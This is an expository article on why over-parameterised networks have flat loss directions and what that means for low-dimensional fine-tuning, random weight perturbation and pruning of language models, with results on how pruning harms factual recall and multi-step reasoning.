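Counting weights and training outputs shows that over-parameterised networks have many flat directions. A network with m outputs and n training examples produces nm numbers on its training set. Keeping one of these numbers fixed to first order imposes one linear condition on d, so a network with N weights has at least N − nm independent directions that change none of them to first order. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment had about 1.65 million weights and 50,000 × 10 = 500,000 training outputs, so at least 1.15 million independent directions leave all its training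 outputs unchanged to first order, whatever labels it learned.

The count doesn't guarantee flat directions in a language model with a thousand tokens per weight, so any there need another cause. One possible cause is the structure of layered networks. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) works out the main part of the Hessian for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU steps. If the weight matrices have rank r, this part has r² dominant eigenvalues, r(d₀ + d_L − 2r) smaller ones and at least (d₀ − r)(d_L − r) zeros, where d₀ and d_L are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a rank of 10, that gives 100 dominant eigenvalues, 19,800 smaller ones and at least 980,100 zeros. But in the formula the dominant eigenvalues exceed the smaller ones by a factor of only about the number of layers, which is far less than the gap in the ten-class network.

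*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives a more general account and applies it to convolutional networks and transformers. Slightly modifying the architecture or the data distribution gives a reference network whose Hessian is highly symmetric, and this symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be equal or exactly zero. The real network differs slightly from the reference, so the equal eigenvalues spread into clusters and outliers. These symmetries differ from the weight symmetries of reordering and rescaling, which would explain only a small part of the bulk.

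### Why random noise is cheap and aimed changes are not

Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 10 and 999,900 eigenvalues of 0.0001. A weight change of length 1 raises the loss most when it lies entirely along a direction with eigenvalue 10, where the increase is ½ × 10 = 5.

A random change of the same length has no preferred direction, and its million squared components add up to 1, so each averages one millionth. The expected rise in the loss is therefore half the average eigenvalue:

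½ × (100 × 10 + 999,900 × 0.0001) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.00055

The random change raises the loss by 0.00055, about nine thousand times less than the worst-case change of the same length, which raises it by 5. The rise is small because only a ten-thousandth of the random change's squared length lies along the 100 steep directions, although they still account for most of the rise. The random change moves a typical weight by 0.001. It would have to be about 95 times as long to raise the loss by 5, if the quadratic estimate still held at that distance.

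Rounding each weight to the nearest available value is probably closer to a random perturbation, because the rounding doesn't depend on the Hessian. There is no particular reason for the errors to line up with the steep directions, so the increase in loss depends more on the average eigenvalue than on the largest. A flipped exponent bit, however, can move a single weight so far that the quadratic estimate is useless.

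Anyone who has the weights can easily find a direction that raises the loss. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian leads to the direction in which the loss curves most. The gradient is also a good guide, because gradients lie largely in the space of the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors, according to a summary of earlier measurements in *Calibrating your confidence* (2026). Training therefore moves the weights in some of the most sensitive directions.

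The effect on the loss of changing one layer's weights also depends on changes in other layers. Engineers who use the Hessian to choose which weights to prune or how to round them usually ignore this interaction and treat each layer or block separately. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters by multiplying random vectors by the full Hessian and by a version that left out the terms linking its 28 blocks. The error averaged 94% of the size of the full-Hessian product. For a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, it was 121%, and the two products pointed in almost unrelated directions. Layer-by-layer methods often work well, so the approximation must be good enough for their purpose, but it poorly predicts the combined effect of changes throughout a network.

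### Intrinsic dimension

Flat directions also make it possible to train a network while letting its weights move in only a small fraction of the possible directions. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, explained the idea with 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100, where the first group has to sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a flat space of solutions with 990 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the difference between 1,000 and 990, which is 10. For the row of three weights that had to satisfy a single equation, it would be 1. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) generalises this difference, which is called the co-dimension of the solution set.

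For a real network nobody can calculate the solution set, so Li and colleagues searched for it with random slices. They set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the random starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of k numbers. Training adjusts only z. A random slice of k dimensions will generally miss the solutions if k is below the intrinsic dimension, just as two random lines in a room miss each other. If the solutions form a flat space, the slice will almost surely meet it once k is large enough. By raising k step by step, one can see where solutions first appear.

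On handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights reached 90% of the accuracy of full training when k was about 750. The result can be stored as 750 numbers and the two random seeds needed to regenerate θ₀ and P. At 32 bits per number, that is 24,000 bits, or 0.12 bits for each weight of the full network. Li and colleagues then compared 20 networks of different widths and depths. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every extra weight added one dimension to the set of solutions.

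The result depends heavily on the 90% threshold. When Li and colleagues required performance indistinguishable from that of full training, the number of dimensions needed varied widely and sometimes approached the full number of weights. Their experiments also share a limitation with those of Denil and colleagues, because both restricted the weights during training.

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to models already trained on large amounts of text. They started from the pretrained weights instead of random ones and measured how many numbers it took to adapt the model to a new task (fine-tuning). RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers to reach 90% of full performance at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed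 774 for a similar task on pairs of questions, which had a hundred times as many examples. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for the sentence task and 8,030 for the question task.

They also trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. The dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining went on, although pretraining did not include those tasks, and the harder tasks still had higher dimensions than the easier ones. Larger models also tended to have lower dimensions, but that comparison mixed models with different training methods.

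### Adapting a model with 13 numbers

Later work has trained far fewer parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training 13 parameters that occupy 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 parameters it reached 95%.

Their method builds on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin trained matrices to it. Morris and colleagues instead split W into its main directions, U, Σ and V, and train only a short list of numbers vᵢ that mix fixed random matrices Pᵢ:

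W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Many layers share the same list, so a handful of numbers changes weights throughout the model.

Training so few numbers worked this well only with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct answers. Training on worked solutions raised accuracy to just 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does better because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about success, while a model trained on written solutions also has to learn their wording.

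The starting score of 76% may make the method look more effective than it is. In a second comparison in the same paper, which takes its baseline from another group's evaluation, the unmodified model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raises this to 91.8%. Some of the gain from 76% may therefore come from learning to give answers in the expected form. The method also helps on harder problems. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were free to change.

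Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, while Llama models generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and all the tests were in mathematics. Morris and colleagues' explanation is that the model probably already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

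Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since supported this explanation more broadly in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They adapted 18 language models by adding one trained vector per layer to the model's internal values. Each vector is the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the unmodified model. Average accuracy over 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, as high as with LoRA, which trained over 200 times as many parameters on one of the models. They also split LoRA's changes into a constant part and a part that varies with the input. The constant part alone kept 92% of the gain on simple operations that the models could already perform, such as repeating the last word, but 74% on arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables, which the models had to learn from the new data.

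So adaptation can consist of selecting among abilities that a model already has, which takes few bits. This does not imply that the model is simple or that most of its weights are superfluous. The 13 numbers work only in combination with 7.6 billion others, all of which the computer still has to store and use. Even a program with no redundancy can have a switch that a single bit sets, however long the program is. The experiments also do not measure how steeply the original loss rises when the pretrained weights are changed or removed.

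### The behavioural recovery rank

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) measures the redundancy of a trained network more directly, by counting the directions needed to rebuild what it has learned. The paper defines a "behavioural loss", which compares an altered network with the trained one instead of with the correct answers. This loss is half the average squared distance between the two networks' outputs on the same inputs. It is zero at the trained weights and can't be negative, so at those weights its gradient is exactly zero and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Both properties hold even when the trained network is not at a minimum of its training loss.

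The next step is to sort the eigenvectors of this Hessian from steepest to flattest. Let θ* be the trained weights and θ_ref a reference point, either all zeros or the weights before training. Matveev and colleagues rebuild the network from the first k directions only:

θₖ = θ_ref + Πₖ(θ* − θ_ref)

where Πₖ keeps the part of the difference that lies along those k eigenvectors and discards the rest. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k for which the rebuilt network performs well enough, by a threshold fixed in advance.

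To know how much there was to learn, Matveev and colleagues trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network with random weights. The teacher had ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs. The students had between 3 and 20 hidden neurons and learned from 2,048 of the teacher's answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different teachers. Each extra hidden neuron adds 21 parameters to a student: ten incoming weights, ten outgoing weights and a bias.

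Each added neuron raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions while the students were narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width. A fit that was free to place this change in slope anywhere put it at 9.5 neurons, close to the teacher's ten. Once a student could represent the whole task, therefore, most of its additional parameters were redundant. This holds for moderate thresholds, but under very strict ones the rank kept growing because many directions with slight curvature then counted towards it.

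Matveev and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each, or 26,506 to 152,970 parameters in total. Here, by contrast, the recovery rank grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count and did not level off, though it remained a small fraction of that count. They took this to mean that the networks still lacked capacity for the task. That is hard to reconcile with the final accuracies, which rose only from 96.7% at a width of 64 to 96.9% at 160.

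This result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found a nearly constant intrinsic dimension on the same digits, but the two methods measure different things. Li and colleagues looked for any solution in a small random slice of weight space, while the recovery rank counts the directions needed to rebuild the particular solution that ordinary training found. Perhaps a wide network could solve the task with few directions, but nothing favours such a solution, and training spreads the solution over more of them. The digit experiment can't settle this because it used only one training run per width and a threshold of at most 92% accuracy.

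The most useful finding for compression is that pruning missed much of the students' redundancy. Matveev and colleagues pruned the same students in three ways: by removing the smallest weights, whole neurons, or the weights whose removal was estimated to be harmless using a simplified Hessian. As the students grew wider than the teacher, the number of parameters that pruning had to keep continued to grow, while the recovery rank nearly levelled off. The methods missed this redundancy because they can only set individual weights or neurons to zero, whereas each flat direction can mix weights from all the hidden neurons.

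The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² depends only on the sum of the two weights, so it is flat in the direction where one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the loss is zero, but deleting either weight alone raises it to 1. Removing w₁ without raising the loss requires increasing w₂ to 2.

Compensation of this kind also helped in the real experiment. When Matveev and colleagues recalculated the output layer after each removal, wider students no longer kept more parameters than narrower ones under neuron pruning, though they still did under the two methods that remove single weights. Part of the gap therefore came from leaving the surviving weights unchanged. The eigenvectors cannot replace pruning, because storing one takes as many numbers as the network has weights.

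### Neural thickets

If most directions are flat, a random step away from the trained weights should usually give a network that is about as good. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that in large language models such a step often improves performance on a particular task. They added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and counted how many of the altered models beat the original by a given margin. The share rose steadily with model size. These steps are not tiny, since the noise has a total length of about 420 in a model with 7 billion weights.

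The altered models were specialists, in that noise that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. The loss on general text can still stay flat because it averages over many tasks, so improvements on some can offset declines on others. Gan and Isola describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a "thicket" of such specialists, whereas around small models they are too rare to find by chance.

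Adding random noise to a model's weights can serve as a training method that needs no gradients. One such method generates up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, tests each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and answers each new question by a vote among them. The results mostly matched or beat those of standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation, though the standard methods gave one answer per question instead of 50. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.8% to 87.1%. In an analysis of one run, 19.0% of the test questions counted as gains only because the answer now had the right format, and 12.3% because the voting models solved a problem that the original model had got wrong.

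*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) connects these findings with low intrinsic dimension. If useful changes lie in a small subspace, a plain score may be enough to guide the search. But Dufour, Gardès and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026) that the gains don't require any change to the weights. They reproduced the original results, then left the model unchanged and added a random number to the output score of each token in the vocabulary. Each member of the ensemble kept its own set of numbers for all questions, so it consistently favoured some tokens over others. They kept the testing, selection and voting the same.

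Changing the output scores raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights, with the same number of copies, gave 74.7%. When both methods had 5,000 copies, they were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changing the output scores was better in three of the other six, all on reasoning tasks, and worse in three, all on other kinds of task. Even random sampling from the unmodified model, followed by a vote, reached 77.7% on MATH-500. The selection step mattered more for weaker models, because most of their unselected answers were wrong.

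Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting explain the gains. They have strong evidence that this explains the voting method's gains, but weaker evidence against the claim that better models lie close by. They say their results don't rule out useful structure around the weights. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola measured the density of improved models up to 32 billion.

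Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. It treats weight noise as a linear shift in the output scores. At the noise level in their experiments, 0.001, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token, but it reproduced only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density on different models at 0.005, where a linear shift probably accounts for less than half of the noise's effect.

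## Pruning: setting weights to zero

Pruning moves the weights much further than small random noise does. If a layer's weights are normally distributed around zero, setting the half with the smallest magnitudes to zero changes the weight vector by 27% of its norm. Removing the smallest 70% changes it by 47%, and removing 90% changes it by 75%. A network can tolerate changes this large only if they lie mostly in directions that barely affect the loss, so the result depends on which weights are removed and whether the rest can be adjusted.

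### Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, and for a given number of deletions it makes the smallest possible change to the weights. But it does not account for how steeply the loss rises as each weight changes, and the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks makes a weight's size a poor guide to its importance.

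Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed in 1989, estimates the rise in loss from the Hessian. Deleting weight i changes it by −wᵢ. If the network is at a minimum of its loss and the weights don't interact, the quadratic estimate reduces to

rise in loss ≈ ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that weight alone. A large weight is then cheap to delete if the loss is nearly flat along it.

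In reality weights do interact, and Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and colleagues proposed in 1993, makes use of this by adjusting the remaining weights after a deletion. Suppose two weights are both 1 and the Hessian is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], as it would be for a neuron that adds up two equally strong inputs with a correlation of 0.9. Deleting the first weight alone raises the loss by 0.5. If the second weight may change by δ at the same time, the rise is

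½(1 − 1.8δ + δ²)

which is smallest at δ = 0.9. Raising the second weight to 1.9 therefore cuts the cost of the deletion from 0.5 to 0.095. The two inputs carry nearly the same signal, so one weight can do most of the other's work. For any number of weights, the cost of deleting weight i with the best possible adjustment is wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.

Scoring all the weights once and then deleting many together is risky. For the same two weights, Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting either one raises the loss by 0.5, so deleting both should raise it by 1. The actual increase is 1.9, because once the first weight is deleted and the second is adjusted to compensate, the second matters far more than its original score indicates.

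Inverting the full Hessian is impractical for a large network, so for a long time researchers adjusted the remaining weights by retraining instead. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, credit Han and colleagues with showing in 2015 that plain magnitude pruning compresses deep networks well when alternated with retraining. Image networks of that period could lose about 90% of their weights this way and keep their accuracy. Without retraining, they could lose much less. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, cite a 2017 result in which ResNet-50, a standard image network, lost about 45% of its weights with no noticeable drop in accuracy.

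### Pruning a language model in a single pass

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, so from 2023 onwards the usual methods for language models deleted the weights in one go and did not retrain. The best known, SparseGPT and Wanda, replace the loss of the whole model with a separate target for each layer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, write this target as

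minimise ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

where W is the layer's original weight table, Ŵ is the pruned one, and X holds the inputs that reach the layer while the model reads some sample text, known as calibration data. On that text, the pruned layer should return nearly the same outputs as the original.

This target is quadratic in the weights, so its Hessian is exact. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian is XXᵀ, a matrix of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, and all the layer's outputs share it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the matrix has about 17 million entries, which is small enough to invert. SparseGPT can therefore adjust the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does.

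Wanda ignores the correlations and leaves the remaining weights alone. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, give its score for a weight as

|wᵢⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖

where ‖xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j on the calibration data. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 10 scores 5 and stays, while a weight of 2 on an input of size 1 scores only 2. Magnitude pruning would have chosen the other way round. The square of Wanda's score is exactly the error that deleting this one weight adds to the layer's output, so Wanda is in effect Optimal Brain Damage applied to a single layer.

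These methods lose some accuracy at 50% sparsity. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) compares them on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, by its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score about 36%, and the unpruned model scores 59.7%. Magnitude pruning of half the weights lowers this to 51.1%, Wanda to 55.8% and SparseGPT to 56.3%. L-ADMM, which finds better values for the remaining weights, does best at 57.7%. That result loses about 8% of the unpruned model's advantage over guessing. L-ADMM's accuracy drops to 52.5% at 60% sparsity and 44.2% at 70%, and at 80% the model does no better than guessing.

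### Scattered weights, fixed patterns and whole parts

All these figures are for unstructured pruning, which can remove weights anywhere in a weight matrix. The file then has to record where the remaining weights are, and an ordinary graphics processor gains little speed from scattered zeros. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that keeps exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, even if all four are important, and recent NVIDIA processors can use it to run faster. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, leaving a smaller dense network that runs faster on any hardware.

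To compare these options, Xu, Lu and colleagues (*Small LLMs*, 2026) trained a network with the Llama 3.1 8B design on 200 billion tokens. They then removed about half of its parameters in different ways and retrained each pruned network on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained networks of the same pruned shapes from random weights on all 250 billion tokens. In the table, a channel is one entry in the lists of numbers that a layer takes in or computes. Accuracy is an average over eight tests.

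| What the method deletes | Method | Perplexity after retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | Wanda | 8.37 | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Single weights | SparseGPT | 8.44 | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Two weights in every four | Wanda | 9.15 | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Two weights in every four | SparseGPT | 8.90 | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Channels | FLAP | 7.97 | 66.5% | 65.1% |
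| Channels | Minitron-width | 9.01 | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Layers, channels and heads | Sheared LLaMA | 8.63 | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Layers | Minitron-depth | 9.41 | 64.4% | 66.2% |

Accuracy falls as the deleted units get larger. A network that lost half its layers scored 1.8 points lower than one trained without them, so the only benefit of pruning in that case was avoiding training from scratch. Scattered pruning kept an advantage of about a point. The ranking by perplexity is different, with FLAP first by a clear margin although its accuracy is only middling.

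Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their experts, can also be pruned by removing whole experts. Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, removed 70% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which reduced its stored parameters from 35 billion to about 12.5 billion. After both models received the same fine-tuning on commands for household devices, the pruned model was 0.37 points less accurate than the full model at carrying out such commands, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pruned model still uses eight experts per token, so each answer takes about as much computation as before. Experts that matter for law or chemistry would be redundant for such a narrow task, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a general assistant could do without them.

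### Retraining at 70% sparsity and above

Pruning gives very different results when the remaining weights are retrained. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) combine the older Optimal Brain Damage method with gradual pruning, in which sparsity rises step by step while the remaining weights keep training. Their cubic schedule removes weights quickly at first and slowly towards the end, so a run with a 90% target reaches 79% sparsity halfway through the pruning phase. They replace the curvature Hᵢᵢ with a running average of each weight's squared gradient. Adam, the standard training algorithm, already stores this average, so the scores take almost no extra computation. They apply a single threshold to the whole network, which leaves sensitive layers with more weights.

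The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B. The first three columns of results are perplexities on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the last is the average over the same seven multiple-choice tests as before.

| Weights deleted | SparseGPT alone | SparseGPT, then retraining | Gradual pruning with retraining | Accuracy after gradual pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 59.7% |
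| 70% | 26.0 | 7.74 | 7.52 | 52.1% |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 42.3% |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 39.7% |
| 99% | No finite value | 35.5 | 19.7 | 37.8% |

At 70% sparsity, performance depends almost entirely on retraining, and the criterion for choosing which weights to delete hardly matters. Plain magnitude pruning followed by retraining reached a perplexity of 7.72, slightly better than SparseGPT with the same retraining, and its accuracy of 52.2% matched that of the gradual method. The procedure matters more at higher sparsity. When Jang and colleagues used their own score but deleted 90% of the weights in one step before retraining, perplexity was 14.1, compared with 11.6 when they deleted the weights gradually. This fits the example with two weights, where deleting the first makes deleting the second more harmful, so it helps to recalculate the scores between deletions.

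These losses are still large. A rise from 5.47 to 7.52 means that encoding each token takes 0.46 more bits, and at 90% sparsity the increase is 1.1 bits. With 99% of its weights removed, the model still predicts text far better than chance, but its score on the multiple-choice tests is less than two percentage points above the 36% expected from guessing.

Gradual pruning requires a moderate amount of computation. It took about ten hours on four GPUs, with 524 million tokens of text, whereas SparseGPT takes 15 minutes on one GPU. *The Unseen Frontier* had reported a perplexity of 27.0 at 90% sparsity after training on 67 million tokens. Jang and colleagues reached 18.8 with the same amount of text. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, reached 21.0, also with 67 million tokens, by training only a small, changing selection of the remaining weights,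 which saves enough memory to use a single GPU.

They also pruned LLaMA-2-70B to 90% sparsity, which gave a perplexity of 11.7. The pruned model keeps about 7 billion weights, the same number as the ordinary LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47. So even when a large model still works after losing 90% of its weights, an ordinary model of the pruned size may work better. More retraining of the pruned model would presumably narrow the gap. In two comparisons between smaller models, Jang and colleagues found that the pruned model did slightly better. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B with 67% of its weights deleted had a perplexity of 12.0, against 12.9 for the unpruned Qwen2.5-0.5B.

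Pruning also saves less memory than the sparsity suggests, because the positions of the remaining weights must be stored too. At 95% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B took up 2.19 gigabytes instead of 13.6, a 6.2-fold reduction. With a program written for scattered zeros, it generated text 3.2 times as fast.

### Sharp collapse past a threshold

Pruned networks often work well up to some level of sparsity and then fail abruptly. Two studies from 2026 treat this as a phase transition, like the melting of a solid. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) removed the smallest weights from two small image networks over 5,000 steps, retraining after each one. They could delete up to 98% of the connections with minimal loss. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy collapsed only when less than 1% of the connections remained. Near the threshold,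 accuracy roughly followed a power law, as physical quantities do near a phase transition. They suggest that the behaviour is universal, but they tested only two networks on two sets of handwritten characters, and the data from one of the four combinations were too noisy to fit.

Pan and colleagues switched off random neurons in networks trained on handwritten digits and did not retrain them. Training on more data lowered the test loss when the fraction of neurons switched off was below a threshold, but raised it when the fraction was above the threshold. Robustness to deletion came partly from how the networks were trained. Those trained with a random 10% of their neurons switched off at each step could lose about 60% before crossing the threshold, and those trained with about 25% switched off could lose about 70%.

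Larger networks also have thresholds beyond which performance drops sharply, but these vary widely. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) puts the threshold for VGG16, an older image network, at about 98% when scattered weights are removed and 90% when whole parts are, but at only about 60% for a vision transformer. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a threshold at 15–20% of the feed-forward neurons in language models specialised in mathematics or programming. The decline looks more like a gradual one that steepens, at least for the mathematics model with 7 billion weights, whose score fell from 94.5% to 89.2% with 15% of the neurons removed, 82.9% with 25% and 57.9% with 35%.

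*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism for layer pruning. It tracks how strongly a model favours the right option in a multiple-choice question from layer to layer. The preference appears suddenly at a certain depth. Removing layers after that point leaves the choice intact, whereas removing earlier ones destroys it. Models with a late transition therefore have few layers that can be removed. Across the models tested, the depth of the transition had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers that could be removed. In Qwen3-4B, the transition comes so late that only about a sixth of the layers follow it.

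The sparsity at which a network collapses depends heavily on how it is pruned. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 1,514 after one-shot pruning but 11.6 after gradual pruning, and gradual pruning produces no cliff in perplexity even at 99%. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* concludes from the recurring cliffs that collapse isn't an artefact of a particular pruning strategy. That may be right, but a collapse after one-shot pruning shows the limit of that method and is weak evidence about how much redundancy the network contains.

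### Facts go before perplexity rises

Much of the early optimism about pruning language models was based on perplexity. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested other effects by pruning Vicuna, a family of chat models, with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, without retraining. Perplexity hardly changed until sparsity reached 45–60%. But on FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, the models stayed within 5% of their original score only up to 20–25% sparsity and then declined quickly. With 2:4 and similar patterns, they lost at least half their score. The answers remained fluent and coherent, so a casual user might not have noticed that they were wrong.

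Jin and colleagues independently found the same thing and showed that other abilities last longer. They pruned models with 13 to 33 billion weights using SparseGPT and looked for the highest sparsity at which the models lost at most 5% of their original accuracy. This was 30% for trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, and 50–60%, depending on the set of questions, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The models could lose 70% of their weights and still answer from a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. They could learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt at up to 60% sparsity. Smaller models trained from scratch similarly recalled facts less well than larger ones but used the prompt nearly as well. Forgetting facts therefore seems to result from having fewer weights, whether the model was pruned or was small from the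 start. One practical remedy is to look the facts up and put them in the prompt.

Newer models have the same weakness. Kodathala and Vunnam applied magnitude pruning to Qwen3-8B in a pattern that keeps four of every eight weights, and its score on FreebaseQA fell from 50.6% to 1.3%. When they instead used another language model to set how much to delete from each layer, with scores based on Wanda, Qwen3-8B scored 25.2% at a similar sparsity. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because the second method had a better criterion and could also delete weights in any position, and they did not compare it with ordinary Wanda applied at the same sparsity in every layer.

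Retraining restores perplexity much better than it restores factual recall or calculation. When Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B-Base gradually to 70% sparsity, its perplexity rose from 6.9 to 9.0 and its average on the multiple-choice tests fell from 65.1% to 57.8%. Its score on factual questions without answer options fell from 25.9% to 14.4%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.6% to 28.1%, and was only 2.4% at 90% sparsity. In one problem, somebody works 45 hours at $10 an hour, with a rate 1.2 times as high after the first 40. The original model correctly calculated the earnings as 400 + 60 = 460. The pruned model calculated the overtime rate correctly as $12 an hour but didn't multiply it by the five hours, so it answered 412. An error like this involves only a few tokens, so it has little effect on perplexity. The retraining used general text,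 and Jang and colleagues think that training aimed at reasoning could recover more.

### Layer pruning and multi-step reasoning

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers that the unpruned models had written. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary.

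To make recovery as easy as they could, they then retrained all the remaining weights on the unpruned models' solutions to GSM8K problems and tested the pruned models on other problems from the same set. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and a Mistral model's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

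The deficit might only reflect small errors that accumulate over long solutions. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues gave models sums like (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama still caused substantial errors, so the model had lost some of its ability to calculate. In programming tasks, removing certain layers made models fail to track which brackets were still open.

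More retraining may help, though perhaps not enough for full recovery. NVIDIA made Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. After about 94 billion tokens of further training, the model still reached only about half of the comparison score on GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, because Minitron differs from their own models in several other ways, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

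### Models that reach the answer and carry on

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and after pruning they often fail to end it. Nguyen and colleagues pruned several such models with SparseGPT and tested them on problems that the original models could solve. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, going from 50% to 60% sparsity raised the share of wrong answers only from 4.5% to 5.4%, but raised the share of attempts that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%. Of the unfinished attempts on a set of competition problems at 60% sparsity, 41% already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then kept checking and repeating itself until it reached the length limit. Allowing four times as much text recovered at most three more answers in any setting.

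When Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned models the original model's solution as input, the 7-billion-weight model at 60% sparsity could still recognise where to stop, assigning a probability of over 0.92 to ending the chain of thought at the right place. At 70% sparsity this probability fell to about 0.04, so the model could no longer recognise the stopping point. When the model generated its own text, it got stuck in repetition. After a repetitive paragraph, the chance that the next one would also be repetitive was 3% in the original model and 33% at 60% sparsity.

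Siam and colleagues saw something similar in their mathematics model. After they removed 30% of its feed-forward neurons, it answered 68.7% of the problems correctly, but nearly all its outputs got stuck in a loop or never finished. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 80.6% and cut the share of such outputs to 22.8%.

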